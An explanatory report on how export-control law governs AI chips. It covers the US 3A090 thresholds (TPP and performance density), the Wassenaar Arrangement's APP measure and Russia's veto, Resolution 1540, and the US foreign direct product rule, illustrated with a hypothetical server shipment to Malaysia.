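# National strategic trade laws and how they control AI chips

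## What a strategic trade law controls and how a chip is measured

A strategic trade law is a national statute that lets a government license, restrict or forbid transfers of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool can cut parts for cars or missiles, and a processor can run a chatbot or simulate a warhead. Weapons often come under separate rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods and the State Department licenses munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Britain used similar controls in the eighteenth century, when it banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth. Several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the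 ban.

The United States added AI chips to its export controls in October 2022 and set the present thresholds a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US dual-use controls, argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. But the chips are general-purpose products, and officials cannot tell from a chip what a buyer may later do with it. Export control law therefore consists largely of rules for measuring a chip's performance and for asking who is buying it and why.

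### One shipment from seller to final user

Suppose a company in Taiwan builds a hundred servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for a data-centre operator in Malaysia. A trader in the Netherlands arranges the sale, and the servers change ships in Singapore. The operator is a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China and will rent out the servers over the internet to customers in other countries.

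The seller begins with the control list, the official list of items that may need a licence to leave the country. Control lists describe items by technical parameters rather than brand, so the seller has to compare the product's data sheet with the wording of the entry. The chips inside a server usually determine whether it is controlled. The US entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and a companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain them. The *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) likewise covers a computer if any chip inside meets or exceeds the limit. Without such a rule, an exporter could avoid the control on a chip by shipping it inside a computer. A listed item does not always need a licence, because the requirement can depend on the destination country.

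Even this step can be hard. One commenter on the 2022 American controls told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a few specialists could follow them, and that smaller firms would either break the rules unknowingly or turn down lawful business out of caution. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculation in 3A090.

An item that is on no control list may still need permission. A catch-all control requires an exporter to apply for a licence or notify the authorities because of what the exporter knows, suspects or has heard from officials about the item's use. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry applies this kind of control to AI chips, which it names as unlisted items. Anyone who wants to export them or move them through the country must give at least 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted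 activity". In the imaginary order the servers are arriving in Malaysia, so this duty would arise only if the operator later sent them on. A catch-all has the advantage that a company cannot avoid it by designing a product that falls just below a technical limit. But it is harder to enforce than a technical limit, because a prosecutor has to show what the exporter knew or had reason to suspect.

Controls also depend on the end user, the person or company that will finally use the servers, and the end use, what they will use them for. The buyer named on the invoice may not be the end user. A US rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists vetting questions that show what officials expect a careful seller to look for. BIS wrote it for chip foundries, though most of the questions would suit any exporter. They include whether the customer lacks a website, whether a supposedly civilian customer shares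 an address with a military facility, whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding firm, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price or ordering more than a firm of its size could use.

The customer's ownership matters too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that US law requires a licence for sales of advanced computing items to any company, wherever it is located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in a group of countries that includes China. This headquarters test puts the operator in Malaysia in the same position as a buyer in Shanghai. If the law were based only on destination, the order would be an ordinary sale to Malaysia.

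The law must also classify each movement. For Taiwan, the servers' departure is an export. American officials may treat the same shipment as a reexport, the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, because the United States claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. If the operator resells ten of the servers to a buyer in the same country, that is an in-country transfer. The crates are in transhipment in Singapore because they change vessels there; if they stayed on board, they would be in transit. The Dutch trader, who never handles the goods, is brokering the sale. If the Taiwanese company's engineers email controlled design files to the customer, that is an intangible transfer, in which technology changes hands without passing through customs.

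Whether a shipment counts as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer can decide whether it gets a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. Officials had reviewed exports of these chips from the United States to users in China under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. If the applicant meets a list of conditions, they now decide case by case. Reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips stayed under the presumption of denial. An H200 shipped from California to a customer in Shanghai can therefore have quite different odds of approval from an identical one shipped to the same customer from Taiwan.

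The rental business is the hardest part of the order to fit into a statute about exports, because a customer in another country can log in to the servers and use the chips without the chips moving. The 2026 rule covers this remote access through licence terms. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list any who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is located, in China or seven other places. Officials can use these terms to control the operator only if delivering the hardware required a licence.

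A licence does not oblige anyone to go through with the sale. In November 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia was no longer shipping its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, to China even though the US government had licensed the sales.

### Resolution 1540 and weapons of mass destruction

Strategic trade controls owe much of their spread to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* of 28 April 2004, which did not concern computing. It ordered every state to keep controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Appendix 11A*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how President George W. Bush called for such a resolution before the General Assembly in September 2003, and how the United States then negotiated the text with the other permanent members of the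 Council. Other governments were annoyed at being left out, and at the request of some of them the Council held a meeting six days before the vote where all UN members could present their views. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the exposure, in February 2004, of the black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. Bush's speech came before that exposure, so the exposure may have hastened the resolution but did not prompt it.

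The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states. The resolution's third paragraph requires "appropriate effective" controls on export, transit, transhipment and re-export, along with end-user controls, measures against illicit brokering, and criminal or civil penalties for violations. It also covers the financing and transport behind a deal. A government that does all this has most of the parts of a strategic trade law, and legal names for most stages of the hundred servers' journey. Kazakhstan, for example, cited its 2007 export control act in a report (United Nations, 2019) to the committee that oversees the resolution. The act covers the export, re-export, import and transit of dual-use and military items, as well as end-user controls.

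The resolution is much less demanding about control lists. The UN Security Council recognised that they are useful and called on states to develop them "when necessary", but it did not prescribe any. According to the WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, the committee does not prescribe any either, and each state may adopt whichever lists it considers appropriate. Many states borrow theirs from multilateral groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of dual-use goods. Two countries can therefore both comply with the resolution even if only one of them controls AI chips.

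The resolution's purpose also shaped how national laws describe forbidden uses. The duty concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver them, and "related materials". The Council defined these materials as items that appear in international arrangements or on national lists and could be used to design, develop, produce or use such weapons. Many states that drafted laws to meet this duty used the same terms. For example, the directive from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry defines a "restricted activity" as any activity that supports the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or a transaction with people engaged in such activity.

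This wording covers only some uses of AI chips. It clearly covers servers for a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads, but not servers for training a commercial language model, however capable the model. Nor does it cover servers that help a conventional army choose its targets, unless the buyer is also involved with weapons of mass destruction. One can stretch the wording by arguing, as BIS did in 2023, that powerful AI models could help to develop such weapons. But a catch-all requires knowledge or suspicion about a particular transaction, and a general argument about what AI might make possible gives an exporter little reason to suspect a particular customer. Governments that want to control AI chips whatever their use have had to put them on a list, which requires a way of measuring them.

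### Total processing performance and performance density

The US entry 3A090 uses two measures. Malaysia copied both, formulas and thresholds included, into its 2025 directive. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register gives it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions per second, at one particular operation: multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist very largely of this step. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already count this way, so in practice one takes the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS or TOPS), and multiplies it by the bit length.

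The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and on many AI chips halving the length doubles the speed. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this increase. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits both have a TPP of 4,800, so a seller gains nothing by quoting one format instead of the other. If the formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

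Many AI chips can skip some of the multiplications by zero in a suitably prepared network, a feature called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this gives, but the rule uses the speed for dense calculations, in which nothing is skipped.

The second measure relates performance to the size of the silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by packaging the processor with memory or a die made with older, planar transistors.

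Nvidia's own figures are enough for the H100. On its product page NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for the standard server version, with an asterisk. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, and without it the speed is half as high. That leaves about 989.5 teraFLOPS, and

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The 8-bit figures give the same result, since half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. NVIDIA (2022) gave the die size as 814 mm² when it introduced the chip. The performance density is therefore 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

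Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives the H20's performance, based on a seller's listing, as 148 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368. A later Tom's Hardware article describes the H20 as a cut-down version of the H100's die. Switching off parts of a die does not make it smaller, so the area is still 814 mm² and the density is about 2.9.

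Entry 3A090 has two tiers, each with two alternative tests. A chip that passes any one of the four is on the list.

| Test in 3A090 | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier: TPP of 4,800 or more | Caught | TPP too low |
| Upper tier: TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Caught | Density too low |
| Lower tier: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Above this tier | TPP too low, by 32 |
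| Lower tier: TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Above this tier | Density too low |

The H100 has more than three times the performance that the simplest test requires. The H20 meets none of the four tests, but it comes very close to meeting one. At 150 teraFLOPS instead of 148, its TPP would have been exactly 2,400, enough to meet the first test of the lower tier. Nvidia kept the chip below the threshold deliberately, and *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

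The density tests are meant to stop a different manoeuvre, splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,958, under the limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy four and wire them together. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, 19.4, so it would still be controlled under the density test. The density tests don't apply below a TPP of 1,600. If the same chip were cut into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both tiers. Linking many small chips is slower and more expensive than using one large chip, which is presumably why the rule stops there. The rule also leaves out chips below 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, which exempts many gaming graphics cards.

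A more serious weakness of TPP is that it ignores memory. Training a large model depends mostly on arithmetic, but running a finished model to answer users' questions, known as inference, often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Before mass production began, SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new Chinese-market chips would run large language models over 20% faster than the H100, although on paper the H20 does less than a sixth of the arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, repeated the 20% figure for the H20 in *The H20 Problem* and urged the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to write controls that cover inference chips. Since January 2026, BIS has considered memory bandwidth as well as TPP when deciding which license applications for China get case-by-case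 review.

In the meantime, IFP argued, BIS should immediately block H20 shipments using its existing powers over end uses. A chip that falls outside 3A090 can still be restricted. By December 2025, the H20 needed a licence for China even though it was designed to comply with the thresholds, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Chinese regulators had also banned its import by then.

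How much a government can do about an order like the hundred servers depends on its own statute. Statutes differ in what they control, both on their lists and beyond them, in what powers they give officials to license, inspect or stop a transfer, and in how they punish evasion. They also differ in how they cover AI hardware, which here means the chips and servers, the machines that make the chips, and the computing power that a customer rents from another country.

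## The Wassenaar Arrangement and its list of controlled computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states about which weapons and dual-use items their export controls should cover. Many states take their control lists from it. The Arrangement has its own measure of computer performance, which is much older than the American thresholds for AI chips and produces very different results.

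The Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Any member of CoCom could block another member's sale of a listed item to the bloc. CoCom closed in 1994, and two years later 33 states, including Russia, founded the Arrangement without that veto over individual sales. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the Arrangement's founding document, the Initial Elements, to a plenary meeting in July 1996. Three related regimes cover other goods: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons.

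The members revise the list every year. Governments propose changes, specialists negotiate them in an Experts Group, and the plenary adopts the results in Vienna, usually in December. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a change. A change has no legal force until a government writes it into national law, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a particular licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page says that changes may take effect on different dates in different states. A country may also adopt one set of changes in stages. The US Bureau of Industry and Security put four technologies from the December 2021 changes into American law in August 2022 and the rest in February 2023.

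The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and every other EU country except Cyprus, but not China, Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so even a limit that every member accepted would apply to those factories only if Taiwan chose to adopt it.

### Electronics and computers on the list

Category 3 of the dual-use list covers electronics and category 4 covers computers. Both include related software and technology, and category 3 also covers production equipment and materials.

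The entry for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, shows how much can depend on a parameter. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), a machine of the usual projection type is controlled if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less according to this formula:

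minimum feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and easily meet the first test. The best machines of the previous generation, called immersion deep ultraviolet, use light of exactly 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so they meet neither test. Chipmakers can still use them to make much finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times.

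Category 3 also has an entry that controls technology for developing or producing a processor core that can handle numbers of at least 32 bits and deliver more than eight 16-bit multiply-and-add results per cycle. The entry includes digital array processors, and an AI chip performs thousands of such operations per cycle. A company that emails an AI chip design abroad may therefore need a licence under this entry even if the finished chip is not on the list.

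Category 4 has entries for "neural computers" and "systolic array computers", but both are defined too narrowly to cover ordinary AI chips. A neural computer must be able to change the connections between its components in hardware, based on earlier data, whereas ordinary AI chips store a network's connections as numbers in memory. Some AI chips, such as Google's, do use systolic arrays, which are grids of small arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. But to meet the definition, a systolic array computer must let the user control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates, which commercial AI chips don't do. Category 4 also covers computers built for extreme temperatures or radiation, and systems for delivering "intrusion software". The entry that matters for an ordinary AI server is the one on performance.

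### Adjusted Peak Performance

The list measures a computer by its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some of the bits holding the digits and others the position of the point. Simulations of explosions, airflow or the weather often need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. The formula adds up the processors in the machine:

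APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second, in trillions. It is zero for a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT).

The members agreed on this formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American law the following April. The formula replaced a more complicated measure called Composite Theoretical Performance. A BIS advisory committee wrote the 32-page *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) to explain the new formula to exporters.

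The American limit was then 0.75 WT. As ordinary computers became faster, the members raised the limit repeatedly, and it is now 70 WT, more than ninety times as high. The UK Government's *UK Export Control List 2025*, dated 16 December 2025, sets the same limit. A lower limit of 24 WT applies to software and technology used to develop or produce computers.

A server in the imaginary Malaysian order has eight H100s. Nvidia gives the H100's 64-bit speed as 67 teraFLOPS when the chip uses its matrix units, so the eight together reach 536. The B300, a newer Nvidia accelerator, has very little 64-bit hardware because Nvidia used the space for units that work on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia lists a 64-bit speed of about 10 teraFLOPS for a server with eight B300s. The ordinary processors in both servers add a little more, which the table leaves out.

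| | Server with eight H100s | Server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed, in teraFLOPS | 536 | 10 |
| APP with a weight of 0.3 | 160.8 WT | 3 WT |
| APP with a weight of 0.9 | 482.4 WT | 9 WT |
| Above the limit of 70 WT? | Yes | No |

The lower weight is probably right. The list's definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64 numbers each, and Nvidia's chips handle numbers in groups of 32. The choice of weight makes no difference for these two servers.

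An eight-chip H100 server exceeds the limit only if its chips are counted together. A single H100 has an APP of 20.1 WT, or 60.3 with the higher weight, and is below the limit either way. The rules add processors together if they work simultaneously and share memory through hardware, but not if an ordinary network connects them. Nvidia links the eight chips so that each can read the others' memory, which appears to meet the test. A thousand servers on a local network count as a thousand separate computers. The list also covers boards designed to combine processors into a machine above the limit, so an exporter can't avoid the control by shipping a server's parts separately.

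The B300 is a much better AI chip than the H100, with more than twice the TPP, the American measure. Yet a server full of B300s has an APP of at most 9 WT, about an eighth of the limit. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so AI chip designers have moved to progressively shorter number formats. As they do, the chips become more useful for AI, but their APP falls or stays flat. Accelerators with no 64-bit units have an APP of zero, no matter how many share memory.

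APP still identifies many of the supercomputers it was designed for, as well as AI servers whose chips are also good at scientific work. It is becoming less reliable even for these, because programmers can use software to make low-precision units imitate 64-bit arithmetic, and a figure for the hardware's peak 64-bit speed doesn't reflect that.

### Why the members did not agree on AI chips

The members could have added a limit based on low-precision arithmetic. Their negotiations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States formally proposed its AI chip thresholds. The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its first AI chip rule on 7 October 2022 without waiting for an agreement, less than eight weeks before the members held a plenary. That plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by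 the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

An agreement would have been difficult in any case. The Arrangement exists to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use items and names no target country, whereas the American rule was aimed mainly at China. Members that sold chips or chipmaking machines to China had commercial reasons to resist the military argument for the rule. Even if they had accepted a common threshold, each could have kept licensing sales to China, because the list sets only which items members control and each state makes its own licensing decisions.

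Russia and Ukraine are both members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia kept its seat after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The trade lawyer Helder (2025) writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* that Russia has vetoed additions to the list since 2022. Many other members have imposed sanctions on Russia, including bans on the kinds of technology the list covers, so Russian diplomats have little reason to help them coordinate their controls.

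The UK Government puts a W beside the entries in its control list that come from the Arrangement. The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Software for designing chips with these transistors has a W because the Arrangement's members agreed to control it in December 2021. A separate entry covers the technology for making such chips, including the settings for individual production steps. It has no W because Britain added it on its own authority. The entry for quantum computers has no W either.

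The veto has not stopped every change. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 and updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. None of the changes that the chair singled out concerned AI chips, quantum computers or chipmaking machines. Russia seems to have accepted routine technical updates, while work on the most strategically important technologies remained stalled.

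### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Several governments have responded by agreeing informally on the wording of new controls, which each then adopts under its own law. This requires no treaty or vote, and Russia has no say. The clearest example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, a rule published on 6 September 2024. It added controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and materials, and machines that print metal parts. According to its subtitle, the controls are "consistent with controls implemented by international partners".

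The British list contains close counterparts to entries on the American list. Quantum computers, for example, are in entry 4A906 of the American list and 4A506 of the British one. Under the British entry, whether a quantum computer is controlled depends on its error rate and its number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits is controlled if it makes no more than one error in 10,000 operations. The error threshold rises with the number of qubits, and machines with 2,000 or more are controlled regardless of their error rate.

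The American rule required a licence to export these items to any destination, with an exception called Implemented Export Controls. BIS keeps a table showing which countries have adopted equivalent controls on each item, and exporters may send an item to the countries listed for it without applying for a licence.

If the table lists Britain for quantum computers, an American company can use the exception to ship a 50-qubit computer with a sufficiently low error rate to a laboratory in London. To resell the machine to a buyer in China, the laboratory would need a British licence under 4A506, and American reexport rules might apply as well. The United States can relax its control on the first sale because Britain controls the resale. Companies in a country that has not adopted the control must wait for an American licence. That gives their government a commercial reason to adopt it, which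 membership of the Arrangement never provided.

The exception works only where two governments control nearly the same thing. The September 2024 rule did not change the American AI chip entry, 3A090, but other governments have since adopted controls closer to it. Britain's December 2025 list has a national entry, 4A507, for any computer that contains a chip from a particular national entry. The American 4A090 is structured the same way. The EU also added some advanced computing chips to its list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the latest update includes "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement, on top of the decisions of its 2025 plenary. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the previous year's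 update in similar terms. The phrase suggests that some members now use the Arrangement to make commitments to one another that the full membership has not approved.

### Repair or a smaller group

The main argument for preserving the Arrangement is that many states use its list. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, told a conference on the arms trade that the lists are a public good, open to every country, and that the Arrangement holds regular talks with 45 non-member countries. Non-members also copy the lists. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, for instance, publishes the same limits of 70 WT for computers and 24 WT for related software. Molnár also argued that common lists make it easier for governments to cooperate with each other and with industry. A company that sells in thirty countries can classify a product once if they all use the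 same entry. Fewer countries in Asia or Africa might adopt a list written only by American allies than one that India, South Africa and Mexico helped to write.

It is hard to say how anyone would repair the Arrangement, because removing Russia or replacing consensus with a majority vote would presumably require a consensus that includes Russia.

Supporters of acting in a smaller group think that important controls can't wait for that. Helder notes that the European Commission called for a way around the blockages in a January 2024 White Paper. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, welcomed the Commission's later decision to extend the EU list without Russia's agreement, calling it "vital for the economic security of European companies". Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which quotes Groothuis, adds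 that a common EU control would spare countries from facing outside pressure alone, as the Netherlands did when the United States pushed it to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The article also reports a warning that the EU should be careful with China, which can retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

A smaller group can act faster, but its members may word their control list entries slightly differently or update them at different times, and exporters can look for the gaps. The group also needs to include the countries that make the controlled items. For AI chips, the most important is Taiwan, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but could join an informal group.

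The two approaches can be combined. The annex *Technical Proposals*, available on a Latvian government portal, sets out new controls that would complement those already agreed in the Arrangement and delete none of them. The most realistic course for AI chips seems to be for governments to keep the shared list for the thousands of items on which they still agree and coordinate the rest among themselves. The shared list is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular AI server needs a licence, since that increasingly depends on national additions.

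The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair. In late November, the Wassenaar Arrangement still listed the December 2025 control list as current, and no statement on the results of the 2026 meeting had appeared by 5 December.

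## The United States Export Control Reform Act and its reach over AI chips

The United States controls AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. The 2018 Act gave the controls a permanent basis. It leaves the technical limits on chips to the executive branch, so two presidents have been able to rewrite the rules for AI chips repeatedly without a new law.

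### Definitions and powers

The Act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, are broad. An item is dual-use if it has both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement applications. Including law enforcement helps BIS, which justifies controls on AI chips partly on surveillance grounds.

The Act defines "export" as either sending an item out of the United States in any manner or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa at a California chip company opens files that describe a processor core on the Wassenaar list, the company has exported the files to China, and it may need a licence before it lets the engineer see them. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the company can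 show the same files to a colleague with a green card.

The Act applies to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology, which do not include computing time. But the Act also covers in-country transfers, which it defines as any change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. A chip can therefore be transferred without being moved, and BIS used this in its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad.

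Congress wrote ten policy aims into the Act, and these can conflict, so supporters and critics of chip controls can both quote it. Officials should preserve the military superiority of the United States, protect human rights and keep items out of weapons programmes. They should also use controls only after considering the effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary. The list of aims also includes a warning that controls by the United States alone are less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere.

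To pursue these aims, the President must control exports, reexports and in-country transfers by both Americans and foreigners. The Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign parties and end uses that threaten national security, and may attach conditions to licences or revoke them. The Secretary may also notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Act's power over what Americans do, as opposed to the goods they sell, is narrower and covers a short list of subjects, such as nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military intelligence services.

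The Act also requires the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls miss. In November 2018 BIS asked the public about 14 broad categories of technology, with AI chips among its examples. Four years later it controlled AI chips under its general powers instead of the special procedure for these technologies. That procedure requires a public comment period, and the Secretary of State must propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime doesn't adopt the control within three years, officials may decide whether to continue it unilaterally. For AI chips the relevant regime was the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto.

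BIS can move much faster under its general powers. Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and consider comments before they finish it, and companies can then ask a court to overturn the result as arbitrary. The Act exempts export controls from nearly all of this, although the government must tell two congressional committees about changes in advance and offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. BIS filed its January 2026 rule on the H200 on a Tuesday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. This speed gives buyers little time to stockpile chips before a restriction begins, but it also means companies must obey a complicated rule as soon as they first see it.

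### From the Act to a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) implement these powers through controls based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any one of these factors can be enough to require a licence.

Most consumer goods are not listed on the control list and fall into a residual class called EAR99, which usually needs no licence. Each entry on the list gives the reasons for control, which determine the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. For AI chips the reason is "regional stability". An exporter can normally sell an H100 to a hospital in Germany without a licence, but needs one to sell it to a hospital in Shanghai.

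The end user or end use can make a licence necessary even when the answers to the first two questions do not. A seller may need a licence to supply even an EAR99 product to a buyer on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties who may not receive controlled items without one. The seller may also need a licence if it knows that an ordinary component is for a supercomputer in China.

An exporter may qualify for one of several standing exceptions to the licence requirement. Otherwise it applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Congress suggested a target of 30 days for deciding applications and prohibited any fee. The regulations also set a review policy for each kind of application, such as case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. BIS can allow or block trade in a chip by changing this policy, without changing the control list.

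### The foreign direct product rule

The four questions matter only if American law applies to the item. The Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but does not define that jurisdiction for goods made abroad. BIS has defined it by regulation. The foreign direct product rule applies American law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, from making chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 it wrote a version for AI chips.

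Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 10,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a data-centre operator in Malaysia orders a thousand. The chips never enter the United States. The British company would work through the rule as follows:

1. It checks whether the chip already falls under American law in an ordinary way, because someone made it in the United States or because controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value. In this case neither is true.
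2. It compares the chip with the control list. A TPP of 10,000 is above the 4,800 in entry 3A090, so the chip is the kind of product that the rule covers.
3. It traces how the chip came about. The rule applies if the chip is a direct product of listed American technology or software, or if an essential piece of equipment in the factory is. British chip designers generally use software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC's factories are full of machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. All five are American companies.
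4. It checks whether the rule covers the destination. The 2022 version concerned chips bound for China, and BIS added other destinations and buyers in 2023. Since January 2025 the rule has covered the whole world, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it revised the regulations in November 2026.
5. It asks the four questions, because a product can be under American jurisdiction and still need no licence. A Japanese buyer with a Japanese parent would ordinarily not need one. For Malaysia, the sale has needed one since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

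The British company therefore needs the US government's permission to ship a British chip from Taiwan to Malaysia. Other governments may object, but the companies involved have strong reasons to comply. TSMC cannot run its most advanced factories without American machines and service engineers, and BIS could cut off both.

The rule can even apply to chips made in China, because factories there also use American equipment. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific models of Huawei's Ascend, risks violating American controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The Act prohibits anyone from buying or using an item they know was produced or supplied in violation of the controls. BIS has little chance of enforcing this inside China, but the warning could deter a cloud company elsewhere from buying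 Ascends. The rule does not cover chips designed and made entirely without American tools, which gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own.

### Entry 3A090 from 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first version of entry 3A090, released on 7 October 2022, covered only chips that met two thresholds. A chip's TPP, as BIS now calls the measure, had to reach 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so slow links can leave fast processors idle.

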